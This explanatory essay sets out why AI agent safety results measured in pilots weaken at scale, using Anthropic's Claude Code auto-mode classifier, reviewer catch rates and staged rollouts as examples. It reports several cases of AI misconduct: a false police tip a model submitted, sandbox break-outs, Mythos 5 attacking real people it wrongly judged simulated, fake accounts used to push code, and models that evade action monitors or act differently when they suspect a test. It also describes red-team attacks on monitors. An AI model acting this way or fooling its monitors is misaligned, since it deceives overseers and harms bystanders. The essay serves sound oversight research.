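A company can also discover harms late, even if it keeps detailed logs. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

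Pilots tend to leave out unfamiliar cases like this one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out buying anything, opening or logging in to an account, giving personal details and making destructive submissions. They did not forbid submitting forms, presumably because whoever wrote them had not considered a murder inquiry.

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, so it probably did little damage. But that also meant nobody outside Anthropic was going to report it, so an organisation that relied on complaints would have recorded no harm.

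The victims of the earlier security incidents weren't much more help. Of the three companies affected in the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, two had not noticed, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

Anthropic's own search also missed an incident. The company had found those three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are complete records of what a model did. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published that result on September 9, less than three weeks before it found the false tip. These findings are consistent because the company considers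 the tip much less serious than the break-ins. But a search for one kind of harm is weak evidence that other kinds are absent.

All of this took place during tests, and Anthropic says the cases in its October report, which it disclosed voluntarily, had minimal effects in the real world. Most organisations that deploy an agent will have neither such complete logs nor the staff to search them, so they will probably find fewer of these cases and take longer to find them.

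### Fewer recorded harms, more real ones

Suppose the agent from the invented pilot goes into wide deployment and attempts harm exactly as often as before. Its reviewers catch half as many of the harmful attempts, and staff report a much smaller share of the harms that get through:

| Per 200,000 actions | At the pilot's rates | In wide deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
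| Attempts that reviewers refuse | 900 | 450 |
| Harms done | 100 | 550 |
| Share of harms that anyone reports | 80% | 10% |
| Harms on record | 80 | 55 |

The recorded harm rate is the real rate, *h*, multiplied by the share of harms that people report, so it falls whenever that share drops by a larger factor than harm rises. Here harm rises by a factor of 5.5 and the share reported drops by a factor of 8, which means a manager would see 31% fewer reported harms. The manager would also see half as many refusals, and could wrongly conclude from the two figures that the agent has become safer.

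Delay in discovering harms has a similar effect while a deployment is growing. Suppose the number of actions doubles every month, and staff discover every harm exactly two months after it happens. The harms they discover in June date from April, when the agent did a quarter as much work. If the organisation divides June's discoveries by June's actions, it will get a quarter of the true rate. Once growth stops, the recorded rate will climb to four times its earlier level over two months, although the agent hasn't changed. Counting each harm in the month when it happened avoids this false trend, but the counts for the latest two months will always be too low.

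### Whether more use makes an agent safer

Many people who deploy agents would object that wide use produces far more data than a pilot, which lets them find and fix more mistakes. This objection has a lot of merit. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 actions has about a 2% chance of appearing in a pilot of 2,000 actions, but it will happen about twice a month in a deployment of 200,000 actions a month. Complete logs can also be useful long afterwards, as they were in August, when Anthropic found an incident from January.

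An agent gets safer after a mistake only if somebody recognises the mistake and fixes its cause. That requires an independent way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, such as a biopsy in cancer screening or a bank's confirmation of who received a payment. Reviewers' approvals can't serve this purpose, because an organisation that treats every approved action as correct will count the mistakes its reviewers missed as successes. If the agent learns from those records, it may learn to repeat those mistakes. Somebody also has to check some of the actions that nobody complained about. A thousand actions chosen at random and checked properly can reveal more about the harm rate than 200,000 unchecked ones.

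The fix also has to come in time. Learning from mistakes as they happen is reasonable for misfiled notes, but not for payments that nobody can recover.

The German screening study illustrates that the quantity of data may have little to do with improvement. The developers updated the AI models three times during the study, but never with data from it. The researchers learned that radiologists were switching software for difficult images through feedback sessions, not through having more data.

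In its own case, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch unintended actions, even though more runs on live websites would have given it more examples of them.

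## Whether automated checks hold up better than people

Most of the losses that implementation scientists have measured come from programs that people deliver, and software is easier to copy than people are. A company can install the same automated check in forty offices, and every copy will follow the same instructions. The check doesn't get tired or need training, and reviewing another 100,000 actions costs little more than the computing power. If the check has a fault, the company can correct every copy on the same day. On this view, the evidence about parenting courses and school programs stops being relevant once an organisation replaces its reviewers with software.

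Automated checks may hold up better than people as deployment grows. This is the best reason to doubt that the evidence from social programs applies to AI agents, and economists who study scaling accept part of it. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues advise that, other things being equal, "technology should be used whenever possible" to maintain fidelity. Their model assumes that the quality of delivery falls, or at best stays the same, as a program grows. A larger operation is more complex and produces more random errors, even if staff and materials increase in proportion. It isn't obvious why this would apply to an exact copy of software. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also point out that different effects of scale can cancel out, so some programs may do better at scale than in their trials.

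Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code is a good test of the objection because it replaced human approval of the same agent's actions and Anthropic has published results for both.

### How the check decides

Anthropic calls this way of running Claude Code "auto mode". According to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the mode began as a research preview on a single subscription plan. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans, so the check has itself gone from pilot to wide deployment.

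Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that in this mode the agent needs no check to read and search files or to edit files in its own project folder, where programmers can usually undo a change. A language model reviews most other actions, such as running a command or contacting another service. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews it again, reasoning step by step before making a final decision.

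The reviewing model has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. It also has to check whether the user authorised the specific action, a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to be able to argue for a bad decision.

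When the check blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

### What the tests found

Anthropic published one set of results in March 2026 and another in August:

| Test | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March: ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
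| March: real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| March: invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| August: dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

In the August test, the check blocked 937 of the planted commands, or 89%, far more than the human testers did. Its catch rate also stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' fell. This is good evidence for the objection's point about fatigue.

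The catch rate is less certain. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

The much larger August sample of 1,053 cases is weaker evidence about the software than about people, because each case had a different tester but the same automated check. If the research company had used only 20 different commands, the check would have been tested on something closer to 20 separate problems, each repeated about 50 times in different sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands there were. The two sets of results also don't show that the check improved between March and August, because a command chosen to be clearly dangerous is probably easier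 to recognise than a real agent's overreach.

The catch rate depends partly on how many needless blocks are acceptable. In March, the quick first step alone missed only 6.6% of the real overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second step reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Suppose the same rates applied to the invented deployment, with its 200,000 actions and 1,000 harmful attempts a month, and that every action went through the check. The full check would let 170 harmful actions through and block about 800 harmless ones. The first step alone would let 66 harmful actions through but block about 17,000 harmless ones, which is about 155 more needless blocks for each additional harmful action stopped. That may be worthwhile for payments but not for most programming.

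By the same rough calculation, the full check would do somewhat worse than 22 careful reviewers, who would let through 100 harmful actions, and much better than six reviewers examining a random 28% of actions, who would let through 750. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has tested the check on that kind of office work. Anthropic similarly describes the check as a substantial improvement for users who had turned off approvals altogether, as many had, but arguably worse for anyone who examines every action carefully.

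### Harm in real sessions

In August, Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity Anthropic examined.

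This comparison is closer to ordinary use than the experiment with planted commands, but nobody randomly assigned the sessions to a mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, especially since Anthropic recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems. The comparison also includes only accounts that let Anthropic use their data.

The share of flagged sessions with severe harm also doesn't measure how often severe harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 63 with severe harm, and the safety systems flagged every harmful session. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total under manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally harmful. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the bias could also run the other way, since auto mode lets the agent work for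 longer and a longer session has more opportunities for harm.

A model graded how severe each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The check has to make a similar judgement about what the user asked for, so the grader and the check could make the same mistakes. If the check wrongly treated a deletion as authorised, the grader might too, and the deletion would not count as unrequested harm, making auto mode look safer than it is. People could test whether this matters by grading a random sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each had used.

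Anthropic sells Claude Code and reports that companies using auto mode get more work out of it, so it has an interest in the result. But it also published the 17% miss rate, calling it "the honest number", and paid outside firms to attack the check. The check probably does better than typical users who click through prompts, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is a poor estimate of how much better.

### One mistake at every site

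Copying an automated check exactly also copies its mistakes. If forty offices use the same check and it approves a bad payment in one, it is likely to approve similar payments in the others. Forty human reviewers will have different weaknesses, so if one approves a bad payment, another may refuse a similar one and warn the rest.

Suppose an agent starts making a new kind of mistake, once in each of 40 offices. If each office has its own reviewer, and each reviewer independently has an 89% chance of catching the mistake, an average of 4.4 mistakes will get through, and there is practically no chance that all 40 will. If a single automated check covers every office instead, and has an 11% chance of being unable to recognise that kind of mistake, it will either catch all 40 or miss all 40. The average is the same, but the chance that all 40 get through rises from practically zero to 11%. A pilot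 that measured only the average harm rate would not reveal this difference.

Real cases are less extreme, because people trained together share some weaknesses and a check's result may vary with the surrounding conversation. But most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its March tests had the same cause. The check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The instructions for judging consent are part of a fixed template that every customer receives, so this weakness probably isn't confined to a few offices.

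A company can correct every copy at once only if it knows how to correct one. Anthropic had tried rewriting the instructions about consent, but as of March it had not found a change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A human reviewer won't necessarily catch what an automated check misses. In the August experiment, the check missed 116 of the planted commands, and the human testers caught six of these, or about 5%, well below the 13.6% they caught overall. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the check's misses had been unrelated to the testers', as in Radpour's example of the laboratory worker and the AI assistant, the rate would have risen to about 90.5%. Reviewers who know the work well might catch many more, but an organisation would have to measure this for the kinds of action that its check misses.

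A widely used check may also attract more attackers, since one weakness would give them access to many organisations. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues discuss this general kind of effect, where the benefit each participant gets from a program depends on how many others take part. Their example is the telephone, which becomes more useful as more people own one. A security check could become less protective as more organisations use it, though the published tests don't measure this.

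### Replacing the version that was tested

A pilot measures the catch rate, *c*, for one version of the agent and one version of the check, and either can change. A school that repeats a reading program next year will probably employ many of the same teachers, but an AI company can replace the model in every office overnight without changing the product's name or appearance.

Changes to automated checks often improve them. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the check, and then gave the check more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. But the test shows that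 a correction can help with new cases, and Anthropic could give it to every user far more easily than a school program could retrain thousands of teachers.

The revised check also missed about 2% of the unseen attacks that the original had caught. If the original had missed 12% of unseen attacks, then out of every 1,000, the revised check would catch about 60 that the original missed and miss about 18 that it caught. An office that mostly faced attacks like those 18 would be less safe after the revision, even though the check had improved on average, and the office's old pilot result would not show this.

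A comparison can also go out of date almost immediately when a company replaces one of the systems tested. Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against 72 attempts to hijack them with hidden instructions, running each attempt ten times. No attack succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with that company's own automatic reviewer. Anthropic noted in a footnote to its post that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the result.

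That test also gives little information about Anthropic's check, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the company's latest models even without additional safeguards. Most of the safety came from a low attempt rate, *p*. If an organisation later switched to a less resistant model, the check would have to stop many more harmful attempts, and this test doesn't show whether it could.

A new agent can lower an automated check's catch rate even if the check stays the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before their release. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that recent models did better than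 earlier ones at avoiding detection by a program that monitored only their actions.

Researchers told the models in that experiment to try to get out of a restricted environment, so it measured what they could do, not how often they would do it unprompted. Anthropic's check is mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes, where the agent usually isn't trying to hide anything. The results don't show that the check has become worse at catching these, but they do show that an organisation can't assume a monitor will work equally well on every later model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers still understand their limits poorly.

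### Different settings and different work

Two customers with the same version of the check can still have different safeguards. The template is fixed, but customers can adjust which services count as trusted, what the check should block, and which exceptions it should allow. By default, only the code repository the user is working in counts as trusted. A company may reasonably add its own storage and internal services so that the check doesn't keep blocking ordinary work. But if one office trusts a single storage folder and another trusts every service its staff have ever used, the check will allow actions in the second office that it would block in the first.

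Offices can change their software's settings, much as local staff in social programs adapt what they deliver. These changes are easier to detect in software because a central team can compare every office's settings in a few minutes. Administrators can also lock some settings for everyone, which no school program could do with its teachers' habits. The central team still needs to know what each office does to decide which differences are sensible.

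The work may also differ between a pilot and wide deployment. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps. It said it had used what it learned from testing to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the published results apply only to Claude Code.

In programming, the check can safely skip many edits because a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but an email can't be undone once the agent has sent it to a customer. The check might do equally well on emails and invoices, perhaps better if the tasks are simpler, but the 89% figure is weak evidence about them.

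### Models that suspect a test

People sometimes behave differently when they know researchers are studying them, and so do some AI models. Participants in a social program vary in how they react, but copies of one model are likely to react the same way. If the model is more careful during tests, testing more copies won't correct the result.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't mean that the model was sure or behaved differently in all those cases, since a model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway.

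Anthropic's own audits looked for a connection between a model's suspicion that it was being tested and its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators used tools for examining the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% of those for three other recent models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism, because the effect on harm matters more than how often a model is suspicious.

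An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model attempts harm in 0.1% of its actions when it suspects a test and in 0.5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during evaluation, the measured attempt rate will be about 0.12%. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary work, the rate there will be 0.48%, about four times as high. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the two rates will be equal.

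XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests of an incident at AISI. It also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Such results can be hard to interpret, because better training should carry over to wide deployment but caution that depends on noticing a test may not.

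A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also cause harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An agent in an office could make the same error and treat a real customer's unusual account as a test case.

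A pilot on real work has one advantage over a laboratory test, because the model has less reason to think the situation is artificial. The advantage shrinks if the pilot's operators use obviously invented records or tell the model it is in a trial.

### What firms allow without human review

Some organisations seem to have become more hesitant to let software decide alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they allowed some changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said the same. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

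The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations that deploy such agents. Even in a random sample of 118, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. The two surveys had separate samples, so they don't show that any particular firm changed its policy. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but this doesn't explain the drop, because the share fell among those respondents too, from 88% to 61%. Opinion among VentureBeat's audience probably did change, but the size of the change is uncertain and the surveys don't establish its cause.

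One possible reason is experience. Of the August respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. This suggests that the gap between tests and deployment is common in software as well as in social programs. But the figure isn't a failure rate, because a firm that launched a hundred features had many more chances to see one fail than a firm that launched two.

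The survey measures what firms are willing to allow, so it can't show whether keeping human approval makes them safer. It also covers automated evaluations as grounds for releasing a change, which is different from checking each action as an agent works. A firm that goes back to human approval gains little if its reviewers behave like Anthropic's testers.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

The prediction that delivery gets worse as more people do it doesn't apply to the check itself. A copy of the check is as capable as the original, and the August results give no sign that it gets worse with continued use. If the check does worse in wide deployment, the cause is more likely to be unfamiliar work, a changed model or different settings.

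Those causes make much of the evidence from social programs relevant again. A lucky or unrepresentative pilot is just as misleading when software does the reviewing. People also still choose the settings, decide which agents the check covers and investigate when something goes wrong. They can do these jobs less well after the pilot team leaves, for the same reasons that schools and clinics did worse after their pilots.

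Automated checks also still fall back on people. When the check has blocked an agent three times in a row, Claude Code asks the user to approve its actions by hand. These are likely to be some of the riskiest sessions, and the user may have approved nothing for weeks. At Gusto, one of the companies that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, and only some of these would lead to a request for manual approval. Asking so rarely avoids the fatigue of constant prompts, but it recreates Bainbridge's problem of an operator who must take over in an emergency with little recent practice. Even if the check works as well as it did in the pilot, its hardest cases may go to someone less prepared than the pilot team was.

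## How to run pilots whose safety results carry over

In the invented pilot, a person reviewed all 2,000 of the agent's actions each month and caught nine of the ten harmful ones. Suppose the organisation then lets the agent perform 200,000 actions a month. Messier records double the attempt rate, *p*, from 0.5% to 1%. The organisation hires too few reviewers, so coverage, *r*, falls from 100% to 30%. The reviewers are new and approve actions out of habit, so the catch rate, *c*, falls from 90% to 30%, which is still twice the rate Anthropic's testers achieved.

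A manager who multiplies the pilot's one harm a month by 100 will expect 100 harms. The formula gives a very different figure:

200,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 1,820

The organisation could try to repair its review process in several ways:

| What it restores to the pilot's level | *r* | *c* | Harms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 1,820 |
| Catch rate only | 30% | 90% | 1,460 |
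| Coverage only | 100% | 30% | 1,400 |
| Both | 100% | 90% | 200 |

Either repair alone removes less than a quarter of the harm, but the two together remove 89%, because *r* and *c* multiply. Each extra percentage point of catch rate stops six of the 2,000 harmful attempts when reviewers see 30% of them, and 20 when reviewers see them all. An organisation that retrained its reviewers and saw harm fall by only a fifth might conclude that the training was useless and cancel it, when the obstacle was low coverage.

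You can't tell which repair to make from the total number of harms. Review here stops 9% of harmful attempts, but it would also stop 9% if reviewers saw a tenth of the attempts and caught 90% of those, or saw 90% and caught a tenth. In the first case, the organisation needs more reviewers or a better way of choosing what they see, while in the second it needs reviewers to read more carefully. A pilot therefore has to measure *p*, *r* and *c* separately, under conditions close to those of wide deployment.

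### Planning for scale before the first trial

An ordinary trial compares no program (A) with the program at its best (B). In *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling* (2024), the economist John List proposes adding tests of scale to that first trial, before researchers know whether the program works. In this approach, which he calls "Option C" thinking, researchers ask why the program might fail when widely deployed and build those conditions into the experiment.

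When List and his colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago Heights, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply to work in such a district. *Will It Scale?*, which List wrote with Omar Al-Ubaydli for *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that the usual approach would have been to recruit outstanding teachers, but thousands of schools could never all do that. A few of the teachers they hired were outstanding anyway, so the study could also show what the curriculum could do with the best teachers.

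The article's thermostat example is closer to an agent's approval settings. Opower and Honeywell developed a smart thermostat that promised large energy savings, but the savings did not appear at scale because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. Engineers could have discovered this earlier by testing the thermostat with the settings customers chose. An AI pilot has the same weakness if the pilot team locks the approval settings but staff can change them later.

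Accounts of Option C differ slightly. VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), also by List, describes its simplest form as testing a scalable version of a program alongside the best-case version. A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes it as a redesign of the whole study instead of an extra group. Running both versions is useful for an agent because, if an organisation tested only ordinary offices and they caught few harmful attempts, it couldn't tell whether the reviewers lacked time or the attempts were too hard for anyone to spot.

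The reasoning behind Option C is sound, but there is little evidence yet on how much better its forecasts are. Most of the examples are failed programs that an Option C trial might have saved.

Prevention scientists have written similar ideas into formal standards. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* requires effectiveness trials to run under the conditions a program will meet at scale, such as having teachers deliver it instead of research staff. Researchers must measure staff qualifications and caseloads, record local changes to core components, and compare the quality of delivery with that in the efficacy trial. The standards also suggest randomly assigning sites to different amounts of training and support to find out how much a program needs.

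The committee cites two findings that bear on AI pilots. Programs that monitored their own delivery had effects two to three times as large as those of programs that reported no monitoring. In criminology, effects were more than twice as large in trials run by a program's developers as in trials run by others. Developers may deliver their programs better, or they may judge the results too favorably. Either way, someone other than the vendor or the pilot team should decide which of an agent's actions did harm. The committee set its standards deliberately high and warned against using them as a checklist for programs already in use.

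### Ordinary offices, ordinary reviewers

Suppose the organisation has 100 offices, and the agent would perform about 2,000 actions a month in each. It could draw ten offices at random, including some that would rather not take part. If a random draw is impossible, it can choose offices that resemble the rest. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) did this with an education ministry that could afford a pilot in only one district. They used national records to pick zones whose schools closely matched the national average.

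IPA similarly suggests working out which staff would be acceptable for the job at scale, then picking at random from that pool. For an agent, this means using reviewers with the same training, managers and other duties that reviewers will have at scale. Manno and Gaubert's *How Early Implementation Research Can Inform Program Scale-Up Efforts* recommends questions for early trials that are also useful here, such as what support the staff actually received and which outside circumstances helped them.

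The ratio of reviewers to actions is easy to get wrong. If the organisation plans to have six reviewers for 200,000 actions, it may hire all six at the start and add offices gradually. With ten offices, they would have ten times as long for each action as they will in the end, so the early results would be weak evidence of how well the planned arrangement works. At the planned ratio, ten offices get only 93 hours of review a month, about three fifths of one person's time.

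Better still, the organisation could randomly assign some offices proportionally more reviewers. Suppose doubling the reviewers raised the share of harmful attempts they stopped from 30% to 50%. With 2,000 attempts a month in full deployment, that would prevent another 400 harms a month for an extra 930 hours of work. At $30 an hour, each additional harm prevented would cost about $70, which managers could compare with the cost of putting right a typical harm.

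Realistic pilots can put real customers at risk, because they use unselected live records. Anthropic had good reason to keep its first browser testers away from sensitive setups. An organisation can reduce the risk by starting with a rehearsal, in which the agent drafts actions on live records while clerks still do the work themselves. Checking the drafts gives an estimate of *p* without letting the agent harm anyone. Measuring *r* and *c* properly requires live use afterwards, because reviewers in a rehearsal know that nothing depends on their approval.

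### Measuring each quantity

Evaluators can measure *p* by checking a random sample of the actions the agent proposes, before review changes any of them. Records of which harmful attempts in that sample reached a reviewer also give a rough estimate of *r*. If a check of 2,000 actions found 20 harmful attempts, six of which had reached a reviewer, coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

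Seeded tests provide more evidence about *c* for less work, because the organisation can create as many harmful items as it needs. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 seeded items, their catch rate for that kind of item is probably between 21% and 40%. If the organisation inserts the items before the software chooses what to send to a person, it can also use the share that reaches a reviewer to test *r*, and the share that anyone stops to test *rc*.

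Measuring the parts can also take less work than measuring the harm rate directly. Suppose the organisation will accept one harmful action in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 actions without harm would be enough evidence that an agent meets this limit. But an agent that causes harm once in 2,000 actions, half the accepted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing that test. To raise its chance to 79%, the organisation would have to check 20,000 actions and allow up to 12 harmful ones. At five minutes per action, the checking would take 1,667 hours.

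Suppose the organisation checks 5,000 proposed actions and finds 25 harmful ones, and separately finds that reviewers stop 450 of 500 seeded items. The attempt rate is unlikely to be above 0.74%, and *rc* is unlikely to be below 87%. Even if both were at those limits, the harm rate would be 0.74% × 13%, or just under one in 1,000. The checking takes about 417 hours, a quarter as many as before. This estimate depends on the seeded items being about as hard to catch as the agent's real mistakes. If they are easier, the estimated harm rate will be too low.

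### Stages and stopping rules

Software companies rarely give a new feature to everyone at once. *SQR* (2018) describes how LinkedIn, which ran over 5,000 experiments a year, gave each new version to a growing share of its users. Its framework divides the process into four phases, each with its own main goal. An agent's release could follow the same principle:

| Stage | Actions a month | Arrangement | Condition for moving on |
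|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | 20,000 | Ten random offices; the agent only drafts actions | Checkers have an estimate of *p* and have found no obvious faults |
| Limited release | 20,000 | The same offices; reviewers at the planned ratio, with more in some offices | The upper limit on the harm rate is below one in 1,000 |
| Wider release | 60,000 | Thirty offices, without the pilot team | Review stops enough seeded items in each of three months |
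| Full release | 200,000 | All 100 offices | Monthly tests continue, and a failure sends the agent back a stage |

The number of seeded items needed depends on *p*. For a limit of one harm in 1,000, review must stop 80% of harmful attempts if *p* is 0.5%, and 90% if it is 1%. If the minimum is 80%, a monthly batch of 100 seeded items works fairly well as an alarm. Reviewers whose true rate is 90% would fall below the minimum in less than one month in 1,000, while reviewers whose true rate is 70% would fall below it in 98% of months. These figures assume independent results, so 100 copies of the same wrongful refund would be a much less reliable test.

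The organisation should write down its conditions for expanding the deployment before it sees any results. Suppose an agent does harm once in 500 actions, twice the accepted rate, and somebody checks 1,000 of its actions each week. The checks have a 14% chance of finding no harm in any one week. But if managers expand the deployment after the first week with no harm found, they have a 69% chance of expanding it within eight weeks. A rule fixed in advance also helps when a manager has already promised the savings to someone else.

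Some events, such as a single payment that nobody can recover or an attempt to use a password the agent was never given, should stop the release until someone has investigated them, even if the harm rate is still below the limit. The rule should specify who can stop the agent and which work goes back to clerks if they do.

When the model changes, the organisation can rerun the rehearsal on fresh records and repeat the seeded tests with new items based on the new model's mistakes. It doesn't have to repeat everything, because much of what it learned about staffing probably still holds if the reviewers, offices and settings are the same.

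### A test of agents and reviewers together

The closest published method to this design comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much human review an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability, and whether the answer holds on new cases.

Their test used 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. Verdicts above a chosen confidence were accepted automatically, and the rest went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement was then:

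*R* = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves. On the first half, they found the confidence threshold that needed the least review while beating the 76% target by five percentage points. They then applied the same threshold to the second half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on that half was at least 76%.

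GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases to qualify, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, whose stated confidence better predicted its errors. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% on the new cases with only 10.9% reviewed, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Fifteen systems qualified, one of them only by sending every case to a person. Across the targets the researchers tried, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

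Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of review at a single target is a noisy measure. A system that reports only a few distinct confidence values has few thresholds to choose from, so it may have to send far more cases to review than the target requires. The finding that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs is more reliable than any single comparison.

The study's biggest limitation is that no person reviewed any cases. The researchers openly assumed that review would give the right verdict 90% of the time. They also calculated the lowest accuracy at which each system would still qualify. At 75%, ten of the 15 systems would not. The cases that reach reviewers are also likely to be harder than average, so reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases could be a poor guide. An organisation using this method would need to replace the 90% with its own measured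 figure.

The target is also much too low for many uses. A 76% success rate may be tolerable for a first pass through old records, but it falls far short of a limit of one harm per 1,000 actions, and 375 test cases are too few to show that a system meets that limit.

Two of the method's rules would improve almost any pilot. The first is that anyone who changes the threshold after seeing the final results must test the changed threshold on new cases. The second is that an organisation can recalculate from existing records if it changes only its target or its assumption about reviewers, but must run the agent again if it changes the agent, its tools or the kind of cases.

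### Relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable

A common recommendation for agents is graduated autonomy, which means starting with close human approval and relaxing it as the agent proves reliable. This saves reviewers' attention for the dangerous actions, and it is much better than leaving users to switch approvals off when they get tired of them.

If "reliable" means that few harms occurred, an agent can look reliable because reviewers stopped its harmful actions. The agent in the hypothetical pilot did harm once in 2,000 actions, but without review it would have done harm once in 200. Approval rates are no better as evidence, since they also rise when reviewers stop reading.

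Even a careful measurement of *p* under full review may not describe how the agent behaves under less review. Suppose an agent enters the wrong delivery address for a customer. A reviewer refuses the change, and the record shows one harmful attempt. Without the reviewer, the agent might send 20 parcels to that address, each a further harmful action that the refusal would have prevented. Refusals also correct the agent during a task, and users may give it riskier work once approvals no longer slow it down. Some models might also behave differently if they can tell that nobody is checking.

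Chatrath and colleagues make the same distinction. When people review only finished work, researchers can replay old records to see what a different review policy would have done. When people can step in partway, a different policy changes what the agent does next, so researchers have to run or simulate the policy to learn its effects. The paper's experiment covers only review of finished work.

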